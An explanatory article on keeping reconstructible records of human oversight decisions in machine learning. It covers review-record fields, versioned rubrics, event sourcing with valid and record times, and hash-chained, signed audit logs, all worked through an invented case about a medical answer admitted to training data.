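# Review logs, versioned rubrics and separated roles in the human oversight of machine learning

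## What does it mean to reconstruct an oversight decision?

Human oversight of machine learning means that people check what a machine learning system produces and step in when something is wrong. Such a system learns its behaviour from training data, so nobody can tell from its code what it will do, and the organisations that build or use it have people judge it at various points. These people make many judgments, such as whether an answer passes or whether a model may go to customers. Months later, someone may have to establish who made a particular judgment, on what evidence and under which criteria.

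For that purpose, the organisation must keep its reviews in a log where nobody can change old entries undetected, keep every version of its scoring rules, and assign certain steps of a review to different people.

To reconstruct an oversight decision is to establish from records who decided what, on what evidence and under which rules. An oversight decision is a person's recorded judgment on a model, an output or a proposed action, such as pass, fail, approve or override. The review record contains every entry about one oversight decision, including later corrections and appeals. A rubric is the criteria, scale, worked examples and tie-breaking rules that reviewers use to score.

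### Where people review machine learning

Human oversight begins early, when someone decides what a model learns from. *ClinAlign* (2026), a project on training language models to answer medical questions, includes scoring rubrics that a machine drafted and physicians revised. A physician who rewords one criterion in such a rubric changes what the model learns to prefer, perhaps without scoring any answers.

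Some oversight decisions are judgments of a model's performance in tests. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), which covers five tasks, experts marked each criterion true or false for the answers of three leading models. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 5 and a written justification, and a second clinician checked every rubric for clinical defensibility, weighting and gaps. The three models also graded the answers, so each expert label was paired with three automatic ones. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn medical consultations, three experts voted to "keep" or "delete" each criterion and wrote comments. Criteria with fewer than two "keep" votes were dropped. A rubric can therefore have its own decision history before anyone uses it for scoring.

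The decision to release a model is also an oversight decision, usually a collective one. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model may advance from one stage to the next, for instance from research to use by employees. In September 2026 the company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. Her statement gives outsiders the decision and a reason for it, but not who weighed which test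 results.

At the other end of the scale, one person overrides one output, as when a radiologist corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a single patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and calls it real-time oversight. It also describes slower work, by developers who watch for a decline over many cases and compliance officers who enforce regulations and contracts. It argues that effective oversight often has to involve several people, levels of hierarchy or even organisations. As a result, there may be nobody who remembers the whole of a decision when someone asks about it later.

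### Answer 17

In an invented case, a laboratory wants to use a model's own medical answers as training data, but only the good ones. Ana writes the rubric for deciding which answers to admit. On 3 March a reviewer, Ben, fails answer 17 under version 2.1 of the rubric. On 5 March Chi overturns his decision, and the answer enters the training data. On 10 March version 3.0 replaces version 2.1. On 1 June an inquiry asks why the laboratory admitted answer 17.

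"Because Chi overturned Ben" is true, and it gets the inquiry almost nowhere. To say anything useful it must be able to answer questions like these:

- What exactly did Ben and Chi judge: which text, in reply to which medical question, from which version of the model?
- Who failed the answer, who overturned the failure, and when?
- What evidence did Ben have in front of him on 3 March, and did Chi have anything on 5 March that Ben lacked?
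- Which criteria did each of them apply, in the wording of that day?
- What reasons did each of them give?
- Did Chi have the authority to overturn Ben, and did Chi have any other part in the matter that might have coloured the ruling?
- Has anyone changed, removed or backdated an entry since March?
- What followed from the ruling: when did the answer enter the training data, and which models have learned from it?

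The rubric and the reasons are harder to reconstruct than they look. The rubric in force on 1 June is version 3.0, and an investigator who uses it will judge Ben and Chi by rules that did not exist when they decided. Any reasons Chi gives in June are recollections of March, made with the knowledge that there is an inquiry.

There is some reason to think that real organisations would struggle with such a list. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, write that after an error or a harm, organisations often cannot establish which version of a model was live, which data influenced it, who approved its release or why somebody made a particular change. The information tends to be scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Their two example scenarios, one in a bank and one in a health system,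 are constructed, so "often" is a considered judgment rather than a count. The health scenario comes close to the case of answer 17. Clinicians use an assistant that drafts visit notes, follow-up care is late for a cluster of patients, and the safety team needs to know, among other things, how often clinicians accepted the draft with minimal edits. Even a complete technical history of the assistant would not include that, because it concerns what people did with the drafts.

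### Explanation, re-execution and reconstruction

It is easy to confuse reconstruction with two other ways of finding out what happened.

One of them is to explain the model. Much research tries to make the inner workings of models understandable, for instance by showing which parts of an input most affected an output. Even if the inquiry learned exactly why the model recommended one drug over another in answer 17, it still wouldn't know why the laboratory let the answer into its training data, since that depended on Ana's rubric, Ben's reading and Chi's ruling.

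The other is re-execution, which means running the model or an automated scorer again on the same input. The output may well differ, and even an exact copy of answer 17 would only show what Ben and Chi were looking at. Chi's judgment cannot be rerun. A person asked to judge the case again in June has heard about the inquiry and has probably worked with rubric 3.0 for months, so they will make a new oversight decision rather than reproduce the original.

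Reconstruction is closer to what Ojewale and colleagues call traceability, the ability to establish which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Of these, decisions matter most for oversight. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers recorded as separate entries, with their reasons and scope, and given the same status as technical data about the model.

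### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) make the most developed argument for putting records of the whole process ahead of explanations of the model, in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They call the goal reviewability. A decision process is reviewable if the people who run it keep the technical and organisational records that others need to assess it, from the commissioning of the system to the consequences of its use.

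Cobbe and colleagues take the idea from English administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions. A court reviewing such a decision generally asks whether the authority reached it properly, not whether the outcome was right (discrimination is among the few exceptions). It checks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant or factually wrong, whether the official actually took the decision or handed it over entirely to someone else, and whether there was even an appearance of bias. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, yet courts have held officials to account for life-and-death decisions without direct access to their thoughts. Cobbe and colleagues think overseers can treat a model in much the same way, by examining who chose its data, what went into it and what people did with the output. They borrow only the approach and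 do not claim that a private laboratory owes anyone the standards of a public authority.

An inquiry into a medical answer also needs to establish whether the answer was medically sound, which a review of the process does not do. But a panel of doctors can assess the medicine in answer 17 about as well in June as in March. Their expertise cannot recover what Chi had seen by 5 March if nobody wrote it down at the time.

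The purpose of these records is accountability, and Cobbe and colleagues rely on a definition of it by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complains that the word has become a dustbin for good intentions and proposes a narrower meaning. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal punishments, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

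In the invented case, the inquiry is the forum. If it can only read a file that the laboratory chose to publish, and cannot question Chi or bring about any consequence, the laboratory has been transparent but not accountable in Bovens's sense. Records mainly help the actor inform the forum, which is the first stage of the relationship. They also give the forum something to question the actor about, but they do not create a forum where none exists.

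It is less obvious who the actor is. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which many people handle a policy before it takes effect, some of them leave, and outsiders can't tell who contributed what. A forum can respond by holding the organisation liable as a body, by blaming whoever is at the top, by treating every member as answerable for the whole, or by judging each person on what they actually contributed. He finds the last approach the most morally adequate. It also depends most on records. Ana, Ben and Chi all contributed to the outcome for answer 17. If the fault lay in a badly worded criterion in rubric 2.1, an inquiry that has only Ben's "fail" and Chi's "pass" will probably blame Chi.

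Cobbe and colleagues make a similar point about explanations. Problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose it was used for, in mistaken assumptions at the design stage, or in the organisation around it, and information about the model does not reveal them. The official procedure does not reveal them either. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually occurs, because daily practice tends to diverge from written workflows. For example, a rule in a manual that second reviewers consult the first reviewer's notes is not evidence that Chi consulted them.

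Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, for reasons beyond the cost of storage. An investigator who receives too much material, or material in an unusable form, may understand less than one who receives a little. They call this the transparency paradox, a term from earlier work on organisations, and note that it can happen through carelessness or by design, since a document is easy to hide among many others. Large records of decisions about people also endanger those people's privacy, and gaps in a huge record are easy to miss. They therefore propose that the information should be relevant to the likely forum, accurate (which for them includes complete and representative), proportionate and comprehensible.

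These tests are sensible, but they require a lot of foresight. In March nobody at the laboratory knows whether the forum in June will be a manager, a regulator, a court or a medical association, and Bovens points out that different forums want different information and apply different standards. Cobbe and colleagues offer a framework but do not prescribe how to build a reviewable system, and they leave the choice of what to record to case-by-case judgment. For a decision like Ben and Chi's, the eight questions above are a reasonable guess at what almost any forum would want to know.

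### From single answers to AI agents

The case of answer 17 involves one text and two judgments. There is much more to reconstruct with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself using other software. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from AI developers, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries produced a report that lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and after it. This requires developers to log inputs, calls to other software, outputs and outcomes, along with traces of the agent's reasoning, such as the plans it rejected.

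The report distinguishes auditability from legibility, the principle that people should be able to understand an agent's decisions. This is roughly the distinction between reconstruction and explanation. The report also notes that several agent platforms make the agent pause before a consequential action and resume only after an explicit, recorded human decision. Each such approval is an oversight decision that may later need to be reconstructed separately. Legal record-keeping duties, such as those in Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act for high-risk systems, also encourage reconstructibility. These developments show that developers and governments now treat reconstructibility as a goal, but not that anyone can yet reconstruct a long agent run reliably.

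### Which requirement serves which question

The first requirement is an append-only log, a record whose entries people may add to but may not change or remove. When Chi overturns Ben, Chi's ruling goes in as a new entry and Ben's "fail" stays. The log then shows who decided what and when, and it preserves the reasons Ben and Chi gave at the time. If the log is also tamper-evident, meaning that later changes leave detectable traces, it helps show whether anyone has altered the entries since March.

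Versioned rubrics help an inquiry establish which criteria a reviewer applied. Each version is a fixed text identified by a number and a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the content. If Ben's entry includes version 2.1 and its digest, and the laboratory has kept that text, the inquiry can read on 1 June the wording that Ben applied on 3 March, even if the rubric has since changed. Chi's entry needs its own reference because Chi, as the second reviewer, may have worked from a different text.

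The third requirement, separation of duties, bars one person from carrying out certain combinations of steps in the same process. It bears on Chi's authority and independence. If Chi had written the rubric, or been responsible for getting enough answers into the training data, the ruling of 5 March would have looked less independent. The inquiry can use this rule only if the log shows who actually took each step.

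The remaining questions, about the exact answer, the evidence and the consequences, depend on what somebody put into the record. If Chi recorded only "pass", the log could preserve that entry intact for years without showing the inquiry what Chi was looking at.

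## What must a review record contain?

The designer of a review record has to decide in advance what each entry must contain, and a sensible way to do this is to ask which question readers will use each field to answer.

To make the case concrete enough for this, suppose that answer 17 recommends a painkiller for a patient with kidney disease, and that criterion 4 of rubric 2.1 requires it to state the maximum daily dose. Ben's review might then produce these fields:

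| Field | Question it answers | Ben's review |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Which answer did the reviewer judge? | Answer 17, with the medical question |
| Reviewer and role | Who decided, and in what capacity? | Ben, first reviewer |
| Material shown | What did the reviewer have on screen? | The full file of answer 17 and rubric 2.1 |
| Model and configuration | Which system wrote the answer, with which settings? | Model version, prompt, temperature |
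| Rubric version | Which wording did the reviewer apply? | 2.1, with its digest |
| Score per criterion | Where did the answer pass or fail? | Criteria 1 to 3 met, criterion 4 not met |
| Reason | Why, in the reviewer's words that day? | "No maximum daily dose" |
| Time | When did this happen, and when did someone record it? | 3 March for both |
| Consequence | What did the decision set in motion? | The answer stays out of the training data |

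An approver's name doesn't establish their authority, so the record needs both. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of AI agents, treats a human decision as evidence and lists what to record about it: the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. Authority belongs in the entry because it changes. Chi may hold a different post by June, and the staff directory will then list the new post instead of the one Chi held when making the decision.

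The field for material shown should also record what the reviewer could not see and the order in which the material appeared. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), a study of how to verify decisions that follow fixed rules, reports both. Three reviewers independently checked 400 pairs of cases, each pair showing one case before and after a change to its evidence. They saw the governing rule, the conditions and the evidence in question. They could not see the reference answers, the models' judgments or each other's answers, and they learned the purpose of the change only after making a first judgment.

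When a machine has already scored a case, it matters whether reviewers see its score before or after making their own judgment. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. *OASIS* (2026), a platform for rubric-based assessment, starts from the machine's score. Each item is pending until a person accepts or overrides that score, and the platform keeps the machine's suggestion and the history of human changes. Evaluators can also accept scores in bulk. An item that someone read closely and an item that someone accepted in a batch without a close reading would both be marked "accepted", so the entry needs to record which happened.

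Scores for each criterion show where reviewers disagree. If the record contained only "fail" and "pass", the inquiry would think that Ben and Chi disagreed about the whole answer, when they may have disagreed about one criterion. Their recorded reasons then explain the difference, although a stated reason may not be the real one. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes how to record people's corrections to AI-generated descriptions of data. Its method keeps the scores from before and after a review and adds an entry for every human edit. The paper recommends that the database require a named reviewer, the model and prompt versions, and a rationale for each intervention. This requirement can prevent blank rationales, but not uninformative ones such as "looks fine".

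### Why the record needs the output itself

If the laboratory uses a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's computers, it should store every answer. The prompt, the model's name and the settings may not be enough to generate answer 17 again. The provider can withdraw the model, after which nobody at the laboratory can run it. Even while the model is available, the same request may produce a different answer.

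Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each possible next token $i$ it computes a number $z_i$, and software then draws a token at random with probability

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the largest number, so in theory identical requests should give identical texts.

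In practice the numbers themselves fluctuate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers process many users' requests in batches, that the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic, and that successive requests may go to different processors. In a passage from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines attributes the fluctuation mainly to changes in load, which change the batch size. The discrepancies start out tiny, but in models that reason at length before answering, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

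*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) measured how consistently current services respond to the same prompt. Its 70 prompts, built from public American regulatory documents on blood glucose meters, went to two OpenAI models, three Claude models and two Gemini models, each through two services. Each prompt was sent, byte for byte the same, five times a day on two consecutive days, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them. Only three combinations of model and service gave byte-identical responses to every repeated prompt within a day: the two Gemini models through Google's Gemini API, and Claude Haiku 4.5 through Amazon Bedrock. This is a strict test, since two texts can differ by a comma and mean the same thing.

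Verdicts on individual items can change between runs, which is more worrying for a case like answer 17. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sorted 1,131 records for a literature review twice under nominally identical conditions. The totals were almost the same, but the two runs disagreed on 94 records, or 8.3%. A laboratory could therefore rerun an automated scorer and get the same overall pass rate but the opposite verdict on the one answer under inquiry.

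Borderline cases are probably the least stable. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an automated judge decided five times whether chemistry answers met their criteria. Depending on how the study framed the question, 2.9% or 3.3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all of them cases where the judge's average probability of "met" was close to one half. People are likely to dispute these cases too. The study's main runs requested the judge under a name that meant "latest version" and did not log which version answered. A separate test that day did log the version and found the same one throughout.

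Sometimes the provider doesn't supply a model version. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of consumer chat products, found no model label in Perplexity's records, and none in 46 of 20,000 records from Gemini. The entry should then state that the version is unknown, so that an investigator doesn't wonder whether somebody forgot to record it.

A laboratory that stores a model's outputs can repeat every later step, even if it cannot reproduce the outputs themselves. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) recorded the model version and a digest of the testing code with each block of replies. It then rescored every reply from the stored text, and every score matched. It could not ensure that the hosted models would give exactly the same replies again, because an intermediary service set the temperature and seed without reporting them. *Arya Forge* (2026), an audit of how a project approves financial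 training data, makes the same distinction. It had AI agents label records without fixing the model revision or the seed, so others can repeat its analysis of the saved labels but cannot recreate the judgments.

Evidence on the reviewer's screen needs the same treatment. If Chi consulted a drug guideline on a website, the page may have changed by June. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI agents that coordinate clinical care, records the version of the care pathway, the time at which the agent received its context, a digest of that context and pointers to the patient's data. Unless the hospital's system keeps old versions, a pointer leads only to the current data. An auditor can use the digest to check that a recovered text is the right one, but can't reconstruct a lost text from it.

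### Capture, store and use

Besides a list of fields, a review record needs a way to add entries and a way to find them later. Ojewale and colleagues divide these tasks into three layers.

The capture layer produces the entries. Ojewale and colleagues attach small pieces of code, which they call emitters, to the tools that engineers already use. An emitter writes an entry when, say, a training run starts or somebody changes the settings of a live model. No program can observe why a committee approved something, so they also provide a command-line tool for recording human decisions. The person using it enters the decision's owner, the rationale, the models or datasets it covers, any constraints, and references to supporting documents. A configuration file determines which of these fields are required.

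When developers choose what to log, they tend to choose what helps them build. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 GitHub projects and found that developers logged performance but left out measures of fairness, privacy and explainability that an auditor would want. The study did not cover human reviews, but a reviewer's reasons are even less useful in an engineer's daily work than a fairness score.

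The store layer keeps the entries in an append-only sequence, with hash fields that make later changes detectable. The use layer lets an auditor check the sequence, filter it by model, dataset or deployment to build a timeline, compare two releases and export the relevant part as evidence. The export can also become an entry, which records who inspected what.

Every entry in the design by Ojewale and colleagues has the same core: an identifier, a timestamp, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free field for details, the hash of the previous entry and of this one, and an optional signature. They designed this core for the life of a model, and it fits a single review only loosely. It has no separate fields for the case, the reviewer's role, the material shown or the rubric version. These would have to go into the details field, where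 one team may write "rubric 2.1" and another "v2.1 (March)". The design does allow for profiles, which add required fields and rules for a particular sector. Their example is a high-risk profile that requires an approval before any deployment. A laboratory could, and probably should, write a similar profile for reviews.

They define three kinds of human entry:

- An approval authorises something, such as using a dataset or releasing a model to more users.
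- A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls, within a stated time or scope.
- An attestation is a statement that something is the case, for instance that the data's licence allows training or that an evaluation is complete.

Each approval or waiver should be a separate entry with its own time, author and scope, rather than a simpler "approved" box on the model's page. One model can have several approvals, from different people and for different groups of users. A waiver can expire on a day when nothing technical happens, which leaves no technical entry to attach the expiry to. Separate entries also let an investigator put approvals and releases on one timeline and see whether an approval came before the release, came after it, or is missing.

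Ojewale and colleagues point out that the order of events does not establish what caused them. Chi's ruling and the admission of answer 17 to the training data both happened on 5 March. The inquiry could not tell from the dates alone whether somebody had admitted the answer because of the ruling.

### Links between entries

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library for recording how an AI-assisted conclusion came about, and builds partly on the work of Ojewale and colleagues. The library has six types of event: a source (a document or dataset), a retrieval (selecting material to answer a query), a transformation of data, an inference (a model producing an output), a decision, and an attestation. Each event includes a record of who or what was responsible and explicit links to the earlier events it depends on. A reviewer can follow these links from any conclusion to everything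 it depends on.

In this vocabulary, the medical question is a source, answer 17 is an inference, and Ben's and Chi's rulings are decisions that link to it. Rubric 2.1 could be another source, but there is no type for a waiver or a correction. The meaning of "attestation" also varies. Nakrani uses it for a person's review and sign-off of an earlier event, which is closer to what Ojewale and colleagues call an approval, so anyone merging records from two such systems would have to account for the difference. PROV, an older web standard for describing where data came from, is more general, which avoids some of these problems. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* maps its records onto PROV, with documents and arguments as entities, reviews and edits as activities, and reviewers as responsible actors.

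Keeping a review record takes little computing time. On one processor core, AuditWeave recorded an event in about 22 microseconds and traced a chain of 100,000 linked events in about a tenth of a second. The main burden is the time people spend writing reasons.

To protect confidential material, an AuditWeave event can hold a document's digest instead of the document. The digest shows exactly which text informed a decision, provided that someone has kept the text elsewhere. Nakrani also states that the library depends on honest recording, so if the review tool enters the wrong file against Ben's name, AuditWeave will preserve the mistake.

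### Corrections as new entries

Entries in an append-only log can't be edited, so the laboratory needs another way to correct such a mistake, and software engineers have long had one. Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) describes systems that store every change as an event, in order, and compute the current state from the events. A bank balance, for example, can be computed from the account's deposits and withdrawals. To find the state on an earlier date, the software starts from an empty state and applies the events up to that date.

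Here is answer 17 as a sequence of events:

| Entry | Recorded | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 February | Ana issues rubric 2.1, with its full text and digest |
| 2 | 2 March | The laboratory's system saves the medical question, the full file of answer 17, the model version and the settings |
| 3 | 3 March | The review tool logs that it showed Ben the full file and rubric 2.1 |
| 4 | 3 March | Ben, first reviewer, fails the answer on criterion 4: "No maximum daily dose." Links to entries 1 and 3 |
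| 5 | 5 March | Chi, second reviewer, has read the full file and entry 4, applies rubric 2.1 and overturns the failure: "The dose is in the last paragraph. Ben overlooked it." Links to entries 1, 2 and 4 |
| 6 | 5 March | The data pipeline adds answer 17 to the training data. Links to entry 5 |

All nine fields appear across several linked entries. No entry stores the current status of answer 17. Software computes it from the entries as failed after entry 4, passed after entry 5, and in the training data after entry 6.

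Fowler points out that replaying an event must not send messages to outside systems a second time, so replaying entry 6 must not add another copy of answer 17 to the training data. A replay also needs any outside information that the original event used. For example, someone who replays a 5 December event on 20 December needs the exchange rate from 5 December. Fowler's solution is to store every response from an outside system. A hosted model is also an outside system, and is less predictable than an exchange-rate service.

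Not every laboratory needs full event sourcing. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern* describes the sequence of events as the authoritative source from which everything else is derived, and programmers have to build the whole application around that sequence. If the history serves only compliance, arc42's *Event Sourcing* notes that a plain audit log beside an ordinary database is simpler. But the log and the database can come to disagree, and someone then has to decide which is correct, preferably before an inquiry begins.

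### The two times

On 20 March Dov, who maintains the review tool, discovers that it logged the wrong file on 3 March. It had shown Ben a preview file, which ended before the last paragraph of answer 17, but logged the full file, as it always did. Dov adds entry 7: "On 3 March Ben saw the preview file, not the full file. Corrects entry 3."

This entry has two dates, and the record needs both. Fowler (2005) shows why with a payroll example in *Temporal Patterns*. A company believes that an employee earns $100 a day and pays him accordingly on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that his rate had risen to $211 on 15 February. The company now knows that his rate on 25 February was $211, but the cheque makes sense only to someone who knows that the company then believed it was $100. Fowler calls the date when something was true the actual time and the date when the company learned of it the record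 time. Database specialists often use Richard Snodgrass's terms, valid time and transaction time.

Entry 7 has an actual time of 3 March and a record time of 20 March. Because every entry has both dates, the laboratory can answer two questions.

On 5 March the record contained entries 1 to 6, the ones with a record time up to that day. Ben looks careless in them because, according to these entries, he had the complete answer in front of him and failed it for lacking a dose that was there. Chi read the same file, found the dose and overturned him.

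To find the laboratory's current account of 3 March, a reader selects every entry recorded so far whose actual time is 3 March and lets entry 7 override entry 3. The laboratory now believes that Ben saw a text without a maximum dose and applied criterion 4 correctly. His "fail" remains in the record as his judgment because entry 7 corrects only the record of what he saw.

The inquiry needs both answers in order to be fair to both people. Chi's remark that Ben "overlooked" the dose was wrong but reasonable given the record of 5 March. If Dov had replaced the file name in entry 3, the remark would now look made up. Chi's "pass" may well stand, since Chi judged the full file. If somebody decides whether it stands, that is a new oversight decision and becomes entry 8.

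Most systems, including the core schema of Ojewale and colleagues, give an entry one timestamp. A second is easy to add, and Fowler recommends recording both the actual time and the record time in any audit log, even if its users care about only one of them. He would let people enter any actual time, past or future, but the record time must always be the present moment. He sees no need to backdate it except to commit fraud. The system's clock should therefore set the record time, not the person who makes the entry.

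Fowler also suggests a way to avoid some of the complexity. A company that wants to explain its bills can save a detailed trace of each calculation when it makes the bill, rather than working out later what its database contained at the time. The review tool could similarly have saved what appeared on Ben's screen. Instead, it looked up a file name, so the laboratory believed something false for 17 days.

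### Edits to scores in Inspect

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), already does part of this. UK AISI's documentation page *Log Files* describes a function for changing a score after a test, for example when a person finds a mistake by an automated grader. The person supplies the new score, an author and a reason. Inspect keeps the original score and every later one in a history, adds an event for the edit to that test item's log and recalculates the totals. It also keeps a log's original tags and metadata, alongside an append-only list of edits to them.

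Inspect uses event sourcing in a small way. People can change some settings while a test is running, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes a function that computes the final settings by applying the recorded changes, in order, to the initial ones.

Inspect's logs have some gaps as review records. Inspect records the author of an edit as text, without verifying their identity, and accepts edits without a reason. The timestamp records when the edit was made, so a correction like Dov's would need the actual time in the additional metadata field. By default, Inspect keeps each item's input and output but saves the raw request and response only for a model's first few calls and for errors.

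The history also depends on people using the right function. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, rescoring an old log adds the new scores beside the old ones by default, unless the user chooses an overwrite mode that removes the old results. After any edit, the user must save the log, which replaces the previous file unless they name another location. Anyone with permission to write to that file could change a score and leave the edit out of the history.

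## How does an append-only log make later changes detectable?

Anyone who can write to the record of answer 17 can edit it without the edit being recorded, as with an Inspect log. Engineers use the word "immutable" for several kinds of protection against this. For example, Ojewale and colleagues call an entry immutable if it is either tamper-evident or read-only, but an outsider may have no way to check whether a read-only entry has been changed.

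### Three meanings of "immutable"

Sometimes "append-only" means only that permissions forbid edits. The database lets the review tool add rows but not update or delete them. This prevents most accidents, and it stops Chi from quietly rewording a remark. But the administrator who set the restriction can lift it, change an entry and put the restriction back, and the entries may then show no sign of the change.

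Write-once storage prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted until a retention period ends. This is a stronger barrier, because an ordinary database administrator may have no way around it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, treats write-once storage combined with a chain of hashes as sufficient for internal audit. But the protection applies only to the stored file. If the laboratory gives an inquiry an export, the inquiry cannot tell whether it matches that file or a second, altered file written later.

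If an administrator changes a log entry, cryptographic tamper evidence lets someone else discover the change from a copy of the log, without having to trust whoever supplied the copy. It does not prevent the change. A laboratory should probably use all three protections together.

### A chain of hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing one letter gives an unrelated one. As far as anyone knows, it is infeasible to find two texts with the same digest, or to construct a text that produces a given digest.

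A hash chain uses these properties to tie each entry to all the earlier ones. If $e_i$ is entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the hash stored with entry $i$ is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining two texts end to end and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The newest hash depends on the one before it, which depends on the one before that, and so on back to the first entry. It therefore serves as a log head, a short digest that commits to every entry in the log up to that moment.

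On the evening of 3 March the record of answer 17 has four entries. Suppose that in May somebody changes the model version in entry 2 and leaves everything else alone. An auditor then recomputes the chain:

| Entry | Hash stored in the log | Hash the auditor computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h_1$ | $h_1$ |
| 2 (altered to $e_2'$) | $h_2$ | $h_2' = H(h_1 \,\|\, e_2')$ |
| 3 | $h_3$ | $h_3' = H(h_2' \,\|\, e_3)$ |
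| 4 | $h_4$ | $h_4' = H(h_3' \,\|\, e_4)$ |

The first mismatch is at entry 2, and every later hash differs too, although nobody changed entries 3 and 4. If the person who altered entry 2 also replaces the stored $h_2$ with $h_2'$, entry 2 passes the check and entry 3 is the first to fail.

The auditor must hash the same bytes as the review tool did. If an export puts the fields in another order or writes 0.7 as 0.70, the digest changes and the auditor gets a false alarm. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that fixes the order of fields and the form of numbers. The chain adds little delay; on synthetic streams of 10,000 events, it raised their median time for recording an event from 6 to 48 microseconds.

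### What a chain alone misses

The right-hand column of the table also contains the hashes needed to hide the change. Computing them requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can replace the old hashes with $h_2'$, $h_3'$ and $h_4'$, leaving a chain with no mismatches.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. By 20 March the log has seven entries, and entry 7 is Dov's correction, the only evidence that Ben saw a preview without the maximum dose. If somebody deletes it, Ben again appears careless, and the other six entries still form a valid chain that ends in $h_6$.

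Ojewale and colleagues overstate what their prototype can detect when they write that auditors can replay the hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The prototype's entries carry no signatures, and its verification function receives only the log file. The function recomputes the chain and reports how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch. Given the shortened record of answer 17, it would report six events and no mismatch, and the auditor would need another source to know that there had been seven.

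Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten different positions. With only a hash chain, their verifier detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the last event because their design stores each event's hash in the next event. An attacker who recomputed all the later hashes would have escaped detection every time, so the 90% detection rate evidently applies only to attackers who don't recompute them.

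The auditor needs an older log head stored somewhere the laboratory cannot write to. Suppose the laboratory sends $h_7$ to a partner hospital on 21 March. On 1 June the inquiry gets the log from the laboratory and $h_7$ from the hospital, recomputes the chain over the first seven entries, and compares the result with $h_7$. If they match, those seven entries have not changed since 21 March. If the laboratory can produce only six entries, one is missing. Ojewale and colleagues do list outside timestamping services as an option for stronger deployments. With such a service, their claim holds for every entry up to the latest head the service has received.

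Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, sets out a proof that two different histories cannot have the same head unless somebody breaks the hash function. For two histories of equal length, the proof works backwards from the shared head. The final step of each chain produced the same hash. If the inputs to that step differed, somebody has found two inputs with one digest, which is supposed to be infeasible. If the inputs were the same, then the last entries and the previous hashes were the same too, and the argument moves back one step. If it reaches the beginning without finding a difference, the histories were identical. (For histories of different lengths, one must also assume that nobody can find an input whose digest is the starting value.)

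An outside copy of the log head also limits backdating. An administrator can change the clock that timestamps entries, but not the dates on which the hospital received its copies. If the hospital received $h_6$ on 19 March and $h_7$ on 21 March, entry 7 was added to the log between those dates, whatever its timestamp. Entries added since the hospital last received a head do not have this protection.

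### Signatures

The signer produces a digital signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the laboratory signs every log head, a database administrator who lacks the private key can recompute the hashes but cannot sign the new head.

Reviewers can also sign their own entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend signing human approvals so that each signature ties the approver's identity to the specific action. Ben's signature on entry 4 shows that somebody with Ben's key wrote it, which a typed name would not show because anyone could have entered it.

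Signatures do not prevent truncation. The signed head from 5 March remains valid, so an administrator can cut the log back to entry 6 and present that head as the latest. Signatures also do not stop someone who holds the private key from rewriting the log and signing the result.

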